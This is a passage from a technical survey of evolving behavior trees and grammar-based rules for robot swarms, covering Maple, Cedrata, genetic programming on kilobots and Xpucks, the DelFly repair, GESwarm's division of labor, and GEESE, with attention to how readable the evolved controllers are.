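At the largest budget, Chocolate overtook Maple in foraging, having found good state machines that Maple's restricted trees cannot represent. A foraging robot may need to switch from one behavior to different successors, depending on what it senses. For example, a robot searching for food should head for the nest when it reaches a black source, but turn around and drive away from the light if it strays into the white nest. A Chocolate state can have an exit for each case. In Maple, each behavior has one condition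 and one successor, so the robot can react to the black floor or the white floor, but not to both in different ways.

Ligot et al. concluded that behavior trees are appealing for swarms but in many settings do no better than state machines. The trees they tested lacked most of a behavior tree's usual logic, so the obvious next step was to write modules that could succeed and fail.

### Cedrata: modules that can succeed and fail

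Cedrata, the successor to Maple, has seven behaviors and seven conditions. Its grouping behavior, for instance, moves the robot toward its neighbors, and returns success when their number rises above one threshold and failure when it drops below another. The search sets both thresholds. Some of the new modules send or receive one of six signals that have no fixed meaning. The tree may have three levels, with up to three children per node and at most four actions and four conditions. Its inner nodes can be any of the four types in the table above.

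Kuckling and colleagues tested Cedrata on two simulated missions, each lasting 250 seconds. In marker aggregation, the robots must gather in an area but can detect only a black spot at its center. In Stop, they must move around until one of them finds a white spot, then all stop as soon as possible. Four people per mission also designed trees by hand from the same modules and under the same limits. These people had experience with robot swarms but not with behavior trees. Each person had up to four hours, an editor for drawing trees, and a simulator for watching the results.

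All of the human designers found strategies based on communication, but the search usually did not. The table shows how many of the ten trees from each set of searches used signals.

| Method | Simulation runs per search | Marker aggregation | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedrata | 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Cedrata | 50,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Cedrata | 100,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Cedrata | 200,000 | 4 | 0 |
| Cedrata with genetic programming | 200,000 | 0 | 0 |
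| Cedrata with grammatical evolution | 200,000 | 0 | 0 |

The methods in the last two rows use evolutionary searches over programs instead of Iterated F-race, with settings from earlier work on swarms. In marker aggregation, the signaling trees that Cedrata found did about as well as the human designs, so the tree space contained good solutions, but they were hard to find. Kuckling and colleagues suggest that this is because communication requires two modules that fit together, since sending signals and responding to them are each useless without the other. A search that rewards only the final score therefore doesn't favor keeping one module before the other exists, whereas a person can plan both at once.

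In Stop, the automatically designed trees relied on the isolation behavior, which drives robots away from one another. As the swarm spreads out, some robot will probably cross the white spot, and the robots later slow down. The scoring rule counts a robot as moving only if it covers more than 5 millimeters in a tenth of a second, so a robot moving at just under 5 centimeters per second counts as stopped. A reader who didn't know this threshold would struggle to see how such a tree could score at all in a mission about stopping.

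Maple did better than all three automatic versions of Cedrata in this mission, even though its robots cannot send signals. In their supplementary material, Kuckling, van Pelt and Birattari (2021) report that Maple's robots explored and then stopped when they had enough neighbors. Cedrata's modules also allowed this strategy, but its automatic versions did not produce it. One explanation they offer is that Maple's rigid structure makes it easier to discover sequences of behaviors, while the freer searches settle too early on a single-behavior strategy. They caution against comparing the scores of the two methods in general, because Maple's robots can sense light and Cedrata's cannot.

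The freer trees were also more cluttered, and all the automatic versions produced trees with many modules that never receive a tick. A reader can find some of these from the structure alone. Exploration and stop always return running, so nothing to their right under the same parent ever runs. Emit-signal always succeeds, so nothing to its right in a selector runs either. Software could remove these modules before anyone reads the tree. This is an improvement on den Toom's evolved state machines, whose unused states were discovered only when the robot ran. Other unused modules are harder to spot because they depend on parameter values or on what the robots encounter in the arena.

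### The cost in performance

In the two missions with real robots, trees and state machines both did better than EvoStick's neural network. This result may not extend to larger networks or to missions for which nobody has written suitable modules. Maple's narrow tree is an advantage over state machines when simulation runs are scarce, but a handicap when runs are plentiful and the mission requires several exits from one behavior. Cedrata's wider choice of trees removes some of these limits, but its search often fails to find the best strategies. Cedrata's controllers lost little performance in a second simulator with more noise, but Kuckling and colleagues had not yet tested them on physical robots.

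None of these scores measures readability, and a tree full of dead nodes scores the same as one without them. Kuckling and colleagues take the success of their human designers as a sign that behavior trees are intuitive to design with. They may be right, but nobody asked these designers, or the students who assembled state machines by hand, to look at an unfamiliar design and predict what the robot would do next.

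## Evolving behavior trees with genetic programming, and reading the result

Maple and Cedrata build trees within tight limits that people set in advance. Genetic programming, an evolutionary search that varies and recombines programs stored as trees, often works with much looser limits, so evolution largely determines the tree's size and shape. The best evolved tree may have more than a hundred nodes, most of which do nothing. To read such a tree, someone first has to find the few nodes that affect the robot's behavior.

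### How trees evolve

*Onboard Evolution of Human-Understandable Behaviour Trees for Robot Swarms* (Jones, 2020) describes how to evolve behavior trees with genetic programming. The search starts with a population of random trees. A common method for generating them, "ramped half-and-half", makes some trees full, with every branch reaching the maximum depth, and lets the rest grow unevenly. The software scores each tree in simulation, favors high-scoring trees as parents, and produces new trees by crossover and mutation.

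Crossover picks a random node in each of two parents and swaps everything from those nodes down. Suppose one parent is a selector that means "if the floor is black, stop; otherwise wander", and the other means "if a neighbor signals, approach it; otherwise turn left". Swapping "wander" with "if a neighbor signals, approach it" produces two new trees:

1. If the floor is black, stop; otherwise, if a neighbor signals, approach it.
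2. Wander; otherwise turn left.

Most nodes in a tree are leaves, so choosing nodes purely at random would mostly swap single actions and conditions. Jones, following a standard guide to the method, therefore recommends choosing an inner node about 90% of the time.

Mutation changes one tree at a time. It may replace a node with another that has the same number of children, replace a subtree with a new random one, or change a number such as a threshold.

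Behavior trees suit genetic programming because any subtree can replace any other. In ordinary code, a random swap could put a true-or-false value in a formula that requires a number.

### Bloat and how to limit it

In the second new tree above, the robot never turns left, because wandering always returns "running". The unused node doesn't lower the tree's fitness, so selection doesn't favor trees without it. Over many generations, such useless parts can accumulate, which is known as bloat. Bloat wastes memory and makes the tree take longer to read.

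The simplest remedy is a hard limit on the number of nodes. Another is to penalize large trees. In *Evolving behaviour trees for swarm robotics*, Jones, Studley and colleagues (2018) multiplied each tree's fitness by a factor that stayed at 1 until the tree used 75% of the robot's available memory, then fell steadily to 0 at 100%.

A search can also favor small trees when it selects parents. In *Behaviour Trees for Evolutionary Robotics*, Scheper, Tijmons and colleagues (2014) drew six trees at random and ranked them by fitness, with size as the tiebreaker. The best one usually became a parent, but if the runner-up was smaller, it was chosen instead. The average tree started at about 5,000 nodes, grew to 7,000 and then shrank to fewer than 150. The best tree of the last generation had 32 nodes, only eight of which affected the robot's behavior.

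Since some useless nodes survive even this pressure, it helps to simplify the winner afterwards. Jones wrote software that applies rules like these:

| Parent node | What the software removes | Why this is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | Everything to the right of a child that always fails | The tick never gets that far |
| Selector | Everything to the right of a child that always succeeds | The tick never gets that far |
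| Sequence | A condition that always succeeds, unless it is the last child | The sequence moves on regardless |
| Selector | A condition that always fails, unless it is the last child | The selector moves on regardless |
| Sequence or selector with one child | The parent node itself | It has nothing left to decide |

One removal can make another possible, so the software repeats the process until nothing changes. None of the rules should alter what the robot does. To check the software for mistakes, Jones ran the original and the reduced tree in the same simulation of nine robots for 60 seconds and compared every position, sensor reading and motor command.

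### A first swarm: foraging kilobots

The 2018 study by Jones and colleagues used 25 kilobots, small robots that move by vibrating. A video projector marked out a circular nest and a food region 10 centimeters beyond it. Robots picked up an imaginary item by entering the food region and delivered it by returning to the nest. Fitness was the number of deliveries divided by the theoretical maximum of 300, which is how many items the 25 robots would deliver in a five-minute trial if they all shuttled perfectly across the gap at their usual 8 millimeters per second.

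The best tree from 25 separate searches scored 0.075 in simulation, or about 22 items, and 0.058 on real robots, or about 17. Jones and colleagues simplified it by hand to three branches under a selector with memory:

1. Drive forward until on food.
2. Turn left and drive forward, repeatedly, until off the food.
3. If the second branch fails, make some extra left turns.

For a robot on its own, this is easy to follow. It drives out of the nest, reaches the food, turns around and drives off again, probably through the nest.

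The third branch shows why a reader needs to know how the sensors work. It includes a condition that is true only if the distance to the nest has shrunk by 59 millimeters in half a second. Jones and colleagues conclude that this can never happen, because a kilobot covers only about 4 millimeters in that time. But the robot estimates this distance from its neighbors' messages, assumes half a meter if it receives none, and averages the last five values. A message from a robot near the nest could therefore lower the estimate by more than 59 millimeters at once, even if the receiving robot stood still.

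Messages from neighbors also affect the second branch, so robots in a group behave differently from a robot on its own. Jones and colleagues say that understanding the tree does not make the swarm predictable, although they hope it will help.

### Nine robots and a frisbee

A year later, in *Onboard Evolution of Understandable Swarm Behaviors* (2019), Jones, Winfield and colleagues moved the evolutionary search onto the robots. They used nine Xpucks, which are e-pucks with a much more powerful computer. The robots had to push a frisbee toward the left wall of a 2 by 1.5 meter arena. Fitness was the frisbee's average speed to the left divided by a robot's top speed, 13 centimeters per second.

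Each robot has a camera that detects blue in the left, center or right third of its view. Its proximity sensors detect walls and other robots but not the frisbee, which is too low. An external tracking system gives each robot a compass direction and the positions of neighbors within half a meter.

Each robot kept its own population of 256 trees and tested them in simulations of the whole swarm. After every generation, it broadcast its best tree and replaced its eight worst with good ones from other robots. Every two minutes, it switched to driving with its current best tree, so the real swarm could improve while the search continued.

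Jones and colleagues ran the experiment 20 times, for 16 minutes each. By the end, the average fitness was 0.21 in simulation. In the last two minutes, the real swarms averaged only 0.085, with results from −0.20 (the frisbee moved the wrong way) to 0.24. Each real result came from a single trial, and in 18 of the 20 runs the difference from simulation could have been due to chance.

Jones and colleagues chose the run with the highest simulated fitness for closer analysis, partly because one tree had spread through most of the swarm. Seven of the nine robots ended that run with tree 806768 or one that behaved identically.

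### From 134 nodes to a formula

In Jones's thesis, software cut tree 806768 from 134 nodes to 20, but it was still "not immediately obvious what the tree does". Jones then reduced it to nine nodes by hand, working out which values each node stored and whether anything used them. For example, one branch only stored a value that another node always overwrote before the robot could act on it. Compilers routinely delete such useless assignments, so better software could probably have done more of the reduction.

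The nine-node tree first checks whether the robot is about to hit something and, if so, turns it away. People wrote this part and attached it to every evolved tree. The evolved part sets a goal vector g, which tells the robot where to drive:

g = (b_y − 20.7 u_x, p_x + 6.55 u_y) if the frisbee is directly ahead,

g = (a vector of length 1 pointing 39° to the left) + 12.3 b otherwise.

The vector b points toward any blue in view, u toward the right wall of the arena and p toward the nearest obstacle. All three are relative to the robot, with x pointing ahead and y to the left.

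The second case is easier. If the robot sees no blue, b is zero, so it drives in a counterclockwise circle. If blue appears in the right third of its view, the term 12.3 b outweighs the other one, and the goal vector points about 15 degrees to the right. The robot therefore circles until it sees the frisbee, then heads for it.

The meaning of the first case depends on the sizes of the terms. The obstacle term p_x is never larger than about 2 and the blue term b_y never larger than 0.32, while the compass terms can reach 20.7 and 6.55. Jones and colleagues therefore treat the compass as decisive. This leaves roughly

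g ≈ (−20.7 u_x, 6.55 u_y).

If the robot faces left, the right wall is directly behind it, so u = (−1, 0) and g = (20.7, 0). The robot drives straight ahead and pushes the frisbee the right way. If it faces right, g = (−20.7, 0). The negative value makes the robot stand still rather than reverse, so it does not push the frisbee the wrong way.

The approximation is least reliable when the robot faces almost exactly left, because u_y is then close to zero and a nearby obstacle could affect the steering more than the compass does.

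The formula also has an apparent flaw. If the robot faces slightly away from left, the compass term turns it farther away. At 10 degrees off, the sideways part of the goal vector is 6% as large as the forward part, and at 45 degrees it is 32%. But as the robot turns, the frisbee moves out of the center of its view, and the second case takes over and steers the robot back toward the frisbee. From the formula, one might expect the two cases to alternate and the frisbee to move left on average.

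### One robot fails where two succeed

In simulation, however, a robot on its own often did not turn back far enough to center the frisbee again. In one example, it switched rapidly between the two cases for a while, then settled into the second and pushed the frisbee around in a circle. A reader could infer the alternation from the formula, but not whether the robot would turn fast enough to keep it going.

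Jones and colleagues then placed two robots side by side behind the frisbee. Neither could push it reliably alone, but together they kept it moving left along a wavy path. When the frisbee drifted to one side, the robot on that side spent more time in the second case, which turned the whole group back. Hand-written collision avoidance kept the robots apart, so it is part of the explanation even though it does not appear in the formula.

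To test whether the pair had simply started in a lucky position, the researchers ran 100,000 simulations from random positions with tree 806768 and another 100,000 with a tree that only drove forward and avoided collisions. Most forward-driving pairs scored close to zero. Pairs with tree 806768 usually found the frisbee and pushed it left, even from farther away.

Jones and colleagues also varied the size of the swarm. Up to seven robots, fitness grew faster than the number of robots, which they take as evidence of cooperation. With more than seven, it leveled off at about 0.3, because there is only one frisbee to push and the robots have a top speed. Nine robots scored 0.27, about seven times a single robot's 0.039.

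### Improving the tree by hand

Since a single robot pushed so badly, Jones and colleagues tried to improve it by adjusting the four numbers in the formula:

| Setting | Evolved | Tuned by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the compass in turning | 6.55 | 2 |
| Weight of the compass in driving forward | −20.7 | −48 |
| Direction when no blue is visible | 39° | 70.3° |
| Weight of the blue vector | 12.3 | 48 |
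| Fitness of nine robots | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Fitness of one robot | 0.039 | 0.12 |

The formula helps explain why this worked. With the new settings, a robot facing 45 degrees away from left has a sideways component 4% as large as the forward one, instead of 32%, so it turns away from its course less sharply.

The faster-than-linear gain disappeared, although the swarm had improved. Such a gain can occur because a single robot performs poorly as well as because the group performs well, so it is not a good measure of how well a controller works.

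Jones and colleagues did the tuning in simulation and do not say how many values they tried. They also did not compare the result with an automatic search over the same four numbers. The improvement shows that people could edit the tree successfully, but it does not show that they needed to understand it to do so.

Reading the tree showed how one robot finds the frisbee and, with some arithmetic, when it pushes. Jones and colleagues needed simulation to discover that a lone robot circles, that a pair pushes stably, and how swarm size affects the result. Reading the tree still made the simulations more informative. Because they knew that there were two cases, they could color each robot's path by the case in use and see how the pair corrected its course. With a neural network, they could have run the same simulations and found the same cooperation, but they would not have known in advance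 to look for two cases.

### When the text is not enough

The other two robots in that run had a different tree, 906737, with a feature that no reader could have found in the text alone. The robot normally accepts only one driving command per cycle. To track this, the program that runs the tree fills the goal vector with the special value "not a number" at the start of each cycle. Any other value means that a node has already given a command.

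One node in tree 906737 reads part of the goal vector while it still holds the special value "not a number". Any calculation with that value returns it again, so the program behaves as if no command has been given and accepts another one. As a result, a robot facing the frisbee alternates between two commands from one cycle to the next. Jones could explain this because he knew how the program worked.

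Names were not always reliable either. Two conditions meant to check for blue on the left and on the right always failed because of a programming error, so anyone who trusted their names would have misread a tree that used them.

Understanding one tree can make others easier to read, though. Jones also examined the run with the best final score on real robots. It ended with seven distinct trees, six of which had the same basic structure with slightly different settings. In most of these six, a robot that cannot see the frisbee drives to the right end of the arena. If it meets one other robot there, it turns a little and stops. If it meets two, it keeps turning until it sees the frisbee.

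### Repairing a tree for a real flying robot

In a 2016 paper in *Artificial Life*, Scheper and colleagues ran a more practical test of whether people can repair an evolved tree. They used a single DelFly Explorer, a 20-gram flapping-wing aircraft with two small cameras, which had to find a window in a room and fly through it. The tree controlled only the steering, and a person controlled the altitude during real flights.

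The eight useful nodes of the evolved tree amount to three rules:

1. If a window is visible, turn left moderately.
2. If a wall is close, turn right as sharply as possible.
3. Otherwise, turn right slightly.

In simulation, this tree flew through the window in 88% of trials, compared with 82% for a larger, human-designed tree. It took longer on average, 40 seconds compared with 32, and passed closer to the edge of the window. The fitness function did not reward speed or a safe margin.

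At first, neither tree worked on the real aircraft. The simulated aircraft needed a radius of at least 1.25 meters to turn, while the real one could turn within 0.5 meters. The real aircraft's steering also responded faster and less evenly, and drafts near the window pushed it off course.

Scheper and colleagues first adjusted the final approach to the window, where the flights were failing. This did not help, because the way the aircraft avoided walls determined the angle at which it reached the window. They then compared each rule's effect in flight with its effect in simulation and adjusted the rules separately. For example, the real cameras never detected the window with as much certainty as the tree required, so the team relaxed that threshold until the window triggered the rule but other parts of the room generally did not.

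After these repairs, the evolved tree succeeded in 54% of real flights. The human design, which Scheper and colleagues had also tuned, succeeded in 46%. They argue that a neural network would have been harder to adjust by hand, which seems plausible, but they didn't try one. Their failed first attempt also suggests a limit to reading rules separately. They could easily identify the rule for the window, but its success depended on what the robot had done earlier in the flight.

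### Trees built from evolved trees

Both of these projects evolved a tree in one step, but Montague, Hart and Paechter (2024) used two steps in *A Hierarchical Approach to Evolving Behaviour-Trees for Swarm Control*. Their nine simulated robots had to carry food to a nest. They first evolved small trees for six tasks: going to or away from the food, going to or away from the nest, and moving closer to or farther from other robots. A second search then combined these into a larger tree for the whole job.

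This worked better than evolving a single tree directly from basic movements such as "forward" and "reverse left", even with the same amount of computing time. The best results came from giving the second search eight different versions of each small tree.

One combined tree that Montague and colleagues pruned by hand is still puzzling, even though it is short and its labels are familiar words. A robot with food moves away from the food region and then, if it is not yet in the nest, goes to the food. Robots without food move apart, which presumably brings some of them to the food region.

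Montague and colleagues suspect that "go to food" serves here only to move the robot forward or backward. The label describes the task for which the small tree evolved, in 20-second trials, but the second search could use the tree for anything that raised the score. Unlike Chocolate's modules, which people wrote, the small trees evolved, so a reader who wants to check what "go to food" does must read another evolved tree, and there may be eight versions of it.

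### Trees that direct a whole swarm

In *Evolving behaviour trees for supervisory control of robot swarms*, Hogg, Hauert and colleagues (2020) evolved trees that replace a human supervisor. A single tree monitors the swarm from outside and sends every robot the same command, which is to disperse or to move in one of eight compass directions. Its conditions refer only to the swarm's center (the robots' average position) and spread (the average distance between them).

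Hogg and colleagues had ten simulated robots find objects in an area of 40 by 40 meters. They used three maps, one open and two with walls, and five arrangements of objects on each. They limited trees to 35 nodes and removed the inactive parts before reading them. The evolved supervisor did better than letting the robots disperse on all 15 combinations of map and arrangement.

One tree, evolved on a map with walls that form corridors, works in four phases:

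| Phase | Command | Condition for the next phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go west | The center is more than 2 meters north of the starting point |
| 2 | Go east | The center is more than 14 meters east of the starting point |
| 3 | Go south | The spread is no longer above 15 meters |
| 4 | Go west | – |

Hogg and colleagues identified these phases by watching an animation of the tree next to the simulated swarm, with colors showing which nodes succeeded or failed. The tree's commands and conditions describe the swarm as a whole, so the reader doesn't have to work out the plan from the rules of individual robots. But the swarm depends on someone or something that can observe all of it.

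Even here, the text does not show how the swarm responds to a command, so it is not obvious why going west should move the center north. On this map, some robots that reach the western end turn north into the upper corridor, which moves the center north. The open map has no corridor wall, so the center stays level with the starting point. The condition for the second phase therefore never becomes true, and the swarm remains at the western edge.

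Another tree evolved on the same map also makes the robots sweep back and forth, but they change direction according to the center's east-west position. This behavior depends much less on the walls, and the tree also worked well on the open map. Someone who knew how the robots move around walls could have predicted this difference by reading the two trees, although Hogg and colleagues explained it only after testing every tree on every map.

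## Rules evolved through a grammar, and the division of labor they produced

Tree-based genetic programming cuts up and recombines the controllers themselves. Grammatical evolution, which Conor Ryan, J. J. Collins and Michael O'Neill introduced in 1998, varies strings of integers instead and uses a grammar to translate each string into a controller. A person writes the grammar and so chooses the words that controllers can contain. Researchers used this method to evolve a group of identical robots that divided a job among themselves, although no rule assigned them roles.

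### From a string of integers to a rule

A grammar lists symbols and the options for replacing each one. The small grammar below borrows its format and some of its vocabulary from *GEESE* (Neupane, Goodrich and Mercer, 2018), which evolves rules for simulated foraging robots. Angle brackets mark symbols that the software still has to replace.

| Symbol | Options, numbered from 0 |
|---|---|
| ⟨rule⟩ | (0) If ⟨test⟩, ⟨change⟩. |
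| ⟨test⟩ | (0) ⟨place⟩; (1) ⟨place⟩ and ⟨load⟩ |
| ⟨place⟩ | (0) at the nest; (1) at the source; (2) on the slope |
| ⟨load⟩ | (0) carrying an item; (1) not carrying an item |
| ⟨change⟩ | (0) pick up an item; (1) drop the item; (2) start ⟨behavior⟩ with probability ⟨p⟩ |
| ⟨behavior⟩ | (0) wandering; (1) heading for the source; (2) heading for the nest |
| ⟨p⟩ | (0) 0.1; (1) 0.2; (2) 0.5; (3) 0.7; (4) 1.0 |

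The software starts with ⟨rule⟩ and always replaces the leftmost remaining symbol. To choose an option, it divides the next integer in the string by the number of options and takes the remainder (the modulo operation, or "mod"). A symbol with only one option uses up no integer. The string 17, 40, 28, 11, 35, 8 works out as follows:

| Integer | Symbol | Calculation | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | ⟨test⟩ | 17 mod 2 = 1 | ⟨place⟩ and ⟨load⟩ |
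| 40 | ⟨place⟩ | 40 mod 3 = 1 | at the source |
| 28 | ⟨load⟩ | 28 mod 2 = 0 | carrying an item |
| 11 | ⟨change⟩ | 11 mod 3 = 2 | start ⟨behavior⟩ with probability ⟨p⟩ |
| 35 | ⟨behavior⟩ | 35 mod 3 = 2 | heading for the nest |
| 8 | ⟨p⟩ | 8 mod 5 = 3 | 0.7 |

The result is the rule "If at the source and carrying an item, start heading for the nest with probability 0.7."

Mutation and crossover change only the integers. Since every choice comes from the grammar, any string of integers that is long enough produces a well-formed rule. The method therefore also works for ordinary code.

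The effect of a mutation depends heavily on where it falls. Changing the last integer from 8 to 9 only raises the probability to 1.0. Changing the first from 17 to 19 has no effect, because both numbers are odd. But changing it from 17 to 18 selects the shorter test, which has no ⟨load⟩ to fill in. The integer 28 then determines the ⟨change⟩, and since 28 mod 3 = 1, the rule becomes "If at the source, drop the item." The robot now puts items down where it found them instead of bringing them home, and the last three integers go unused.

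Crossover can cause the same kind of disruption, because a piece of string may have a different meaning in the child than it had in the parent. Tree-based genetic programming, by contrast, moves whole branches intact.

### The grammar as a vocabulary

The small grammar can produce 153 rules (nine tests times 17 changes), all built from 15 phrases. A reader who knows these phrases can understand any rule the search might return. But none of the phrases refers to other robots, so the search cannot produce a rule about neighbors, even if one would be useful.

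The full grammar of Neupane and colleagues includes words for sending and receiving signals. Each rule combines one of seven states, seven conditions that can each be true, false or ignored, and one of 55 changes. This gives about 842,000 possible rules, and a controller contains several.

Small changes to a grammar therefore change what a controller can do. *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025) evolves blocks of Python code for agents in a simulated computer network. In its baseline grammar, a program can aim its actions at the newest, the oldest or a random machine on its list. Three variants each allow only one of these targets, which shrinks the search space. Another variant adds conditional statements, which enlarges the search space but permits more nuanced programs.

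A grammar can also speed up the search by excluding useless programs, which Neupane and colleagues give as one of the method's main benefits. The speedup is not guaranteed, however. In *PĀŅINI*, Debnath (2026) presents a readable grammar for robots' skills and bodies, and finds that searching with it does not consistently beat generic optimization.

### GESwarm's rules

Ferrante, Duenez-Guzman and colleagues (2013) brought grammatical evolution to robot swarms with a method called GESwarm. A GESwarm controller is a list of rules, and the search decides how many there are. In a later foraging study, each rule had these parts:

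| Part | What it can contain |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | Where the robot is, whether it is carrying an item, and the values of its internal variables |
| Current behavior | One or more of phototaxis, anti-phototaxis and random walk |
| Actions | Pick up an item, drop it, change behavior or change an internal variable |
| Probability | The chance that the robot carries out the actions when the rule applies |

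The robot goes through the rules in order. A rule applies if all its preconditions hold and the robot is performing one of the behaviors listed in the rule. The resulting controller resembles a probabilistic finite-state machine, with the behaviors as states and the rules as transitions, but one rule can apply to several states.

The internal variables make some rules harder to read. One records whether the robot is set to pick up an item, but two others have no fixed meaning. A reader has to work out what they stand for by comparing the rules that set them with the rules that check them.

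Ferrante and colleagues (2013) compared evolved foraging controllers with one they had written by hand on performance, scalability to different group sizes, and flexibility. They reported that evolved behaviors can outperform the hand-written one.

### Four identical robots on a slope

Some leafcutter ants divide their work, with some cutting leaves in a tree and dropping the pieces while others carry the pieces from the ground to the nest. *Evolution of Self-Organized Task Specialization in Robot Swarms* (Ferrante, Turgut and colleagues, 2015) sets up a similar situation for four simulated robots. The nest lies below an eight-degree slope, and the items lie in a source area at the top. Items dropped on the slope slide into a pile at the bottom, called the cache. The score is the number of items that reach the nest in 5,000 seconds.

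The robots drive at 15 centimeters per second on flat ground and 23 down the slope, but climb at no more than 1.5, so each meter of climbing takes at least 67 seconds. A robot that carries every item home by itself has to climb the slope once per item, while one that stays at the top and drops items onto the slope climbs it only once.

To find the best division of labor, Ferrante and colleagues first wrote three strategies by hand. A dropper stays at the top and drops items onto the slope, a collector stays at the bottom and carries items from the cache to the nest, and a generalist does the whole job alone. They then tested every possible mix of these strategies in a team of four robots. On the slope, two droppers and two collectors did best, averaging 144 items. In a flat arena of the same size, four generalists did best, averaging 120.

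For the evolutionary experiments, the researchers removed these strategies and left only GESwarm's basic behaviors and actions, with obstacle avoidance always switched on. All four robots in a group used the same controller. The researchers ran 22 searches, the most they could complete in three months on a computer cluster. Each search lasted 2,000 generations of 100 controllers, and the software tested each controller three times, for a total of about 600,000 simulations per search.

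In 13 of the 22 searches, the final controller delivered most of its items by passing them from one robot to another. Once a search reached this strategy, it never went back to generalists. Some of the other searches got stuck with generalists, and some produced robots that moved badly.

The eight best controllers had between 4 and 11 rules and passed on 92% of their items. The best one delivered 135 items on average, compared with 144 for the hand-written mix. Ferrante and colleagues report that this difference was not significant, but it was very close, with a test statistic of 2.01 against a threshold of about 2.02. The evolved controller was probably a little worse than the hand-written mix, and its results varied more from run to run. Still, it came close even though nobody had defined the dropper and collector roles for the search.

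The score rewarded only deliveries, and Ferrante and colleagues emphasize that they gave the search no information about how to divide the task. But the vocabulary contained a hint. The robots could sense whether they were at the source, on the slope, in the cache area or at the nest, so the experimenters had already named the cache area, where one robot hands over to another.

The division of labor depended on the slope. The same kind of search never produced one in a flat arena, where passing an item on does not save any robot a climb.

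The researchers also argue that the neural networks common in evolutionary robotics could not have produced this result, but they did not test this. They describe the additions a network would need, such as a memory and a way to switch between behaviors at random, as future work.

### How the roles arise

In a typical run of one of the evolved controllers, all four robots first drive up to the source. After 500 to 1,000 seconds, two of them are dropping items onto the slope and the other two are collecting from the cache. The robots switch roles as the cache changes, with more moving down as it fills and going back up when it empties.

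A few rules are enough for this. The following three are a simplified illustration, not one of the evolved controllers:

1. If an item is within reach and the robot is not carrying one, it picks the item up and heads for the nest.
2. If the robot is on the slope and carrying an item, it drops the item. With a probability of 0.9 it then turns back toward the source.
3. If the robot is at the nest, it drops any item it is carrying and heads for the source.

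At the start there is no cache, so every robot climbs to the source and begins to drop items. After each drop, a robot has a 10% chance of driving on downhill. If it does, it finds the piled-up items at the bottom and takes one to the nest. It then heads for the source again, but if it meets another item in the cache, it takes that one to the nest too, so it climbs the slope only when it finds nothing on the way.

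Ferrante and colleagues' evolved controllers work on the same principle. Chance brings robots down from the source, and the cache determines whether they stay down. The robots coordinate through stigmergy, each responding to the items others have left behind. None of the controllers evolved a response threshold, a mechanism from models of insect colonies in which an animal takes up a task once the need for it is great enough, although three of the eight best controllers used memory variables that could have served as one.

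### What a reader could have foreseen

A reader who knew the arena could predict a lot about the robots' behavior from the three illustrative rules. The rules contain one loop between the source and the slope and another between the cache and the nest, so a robot can act as either a dropper or a collector. The reader could also see that a full cache keeps robots at the bottom and an empty one sends them up, and could calculate that a robot drops ten items on average before it comes down.

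Readers need to know the arena to understand these rules. Dropping an item halfway home looks like a mistake unless they know that dropped items slide downhill and that climbing is slow, and neither fact appears in the rules. To read the rules in GESwarm's own vocabulary, they would also need to know that the lamp is far away on the source side, so "phototaxis" means driving toward the source.

The number of robots at the top at a given time is much harder to predict. The time a robot spends at the bottom depends on the size of the cache, which depends on what the other three robots are doing. A reader would need a simulation or a mathematical model of the whole group to predict the even split, how long the split takes to develop, or the number of deliveries.

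Evolved controllers can have more rules than this, as well as memory variables, so tracing their loops takes longer. With two of the 22 controllers, the robots moved at a decent speed and passed on most of their items, but performed poorly because they kept picking up and dropping items in every part of the arena. A careful reader might find this flaw in the rules by checking whether the robots drop items only on the slope.

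Ferrante and colleagues also tested the evolved rules with 20 robots. With the eight best controllers, five times as many robots delivered 4.4 times as many items. The researchers enlarged the arena in proportion, so each robot had as much space as before. The result therefore gives little evidence of how 20 robots would perform if they had to share the original slope.

### GEESE: evolution inside the swarm

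In GESwarm, a central program runs the search and gives all robots the same controller. In GEESE, each of 100 simulated robots carries its own string of integers. When robots meet, they exchange strings. Each robot then recombines and mutates the strings it has collected, and adopts a new one if it is better than its current string.

Neupane and colleagues tested this on a foraging task that lasted 284 time steps:

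| Controller | Food collected |
|---|---|
| 13 rules written by hand | 77 units |
| Standard grammatical evolution | 56 units |
| GEESE, a program with 8 rules | 83 units |

The GEESE program used signals to share information about the food, while the programs from standard grammatical evolution did not communicate, although the grammar allowed it. Automatic searches with Cedrata's behavior trees also mostly failed to discover communication.

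To show that people can read the evolved rules, Neupane and colleagues explain two of the eight. One sends a robot back to the source after it has dropped its food at the nest. The other gives a robot that is wandering or heading for the source a 0.7 chance of starting to listen for signals. They describe this as switching to listening "occasionally", which is accurate only if the rule's preconditions seldom hold. While they hold, the robot has a 91% chance of switching within two steps.

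A year later, *Learning Swarm Behaviors using Grammatical Evolution and Behavior Trees* (Neupane and Goodrich, 2019) applied the method to behavior trees instead of rules. Neupane and Goodrich examine one evolved tree and identify a branch for each of four activities: picking up food, dropping it, exploring and moving away from the nest. The tree has some oddities, such as making a robot drop its food when objects are nearby. They call the tree readable but describe this as a subjective observation they had yet to quantify.

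They also found that a swarm with a mixture of these imperfect trees did better than swarms in which every robot had the same tree, whether that tree was hand-written or the best one evolved. Reading a single tree, even the best, is therefore a poor way to understand such a swarm.

### BeTr-GEESE: simple programs, opaque swarm

The next version, BeTr-GEESE, builds its trees from goals, using a pattern of postcondition, precondition and action (Neupane and Goodrich, 2022, *Efficiently Evolving Swarm Behaviors Using Grammatical Evolution With PPA-style Behavior Trees*). In the branch for picking up food, a selector first checks whether the robot is already carrying food (the postcondition). If it is, there is nothing to do. If not, a sequence checks that there is food the robot can carry (the precondition) and then has the robot pick it up. Such a branch is easy to read because it shows the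 purpose of the action along with the action.

This structure also provides the score, so nobody has to write a new fitness function for each task. A robot gains a point when a postcondition is met and another when the whole tree succeeds, and it loses two when it violates a constraint. It also earns credit for visiting new places and for having varied behaviors in its tree.

Neupane and Goodrich tried this on foraging and on nest maintenance, in which robots clear debris away from the nest. They counted a run as successful if the robots moved more than 80% of the items while evolving. BeTr-GEESE succeeded in 75% of runs and its predecessor in 9.3%.

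But the swarm failed at foraging once evolution stopped. Foraging requires at least four branches, for finding the food, picking it up, bringing it back and dropping it, but 97.8% of the 3,235 different programs that evolved in 100 runs had just one. A hundred copies of the best robot could not forage, and mixtures of the best robots brought back less than 1% of the food.

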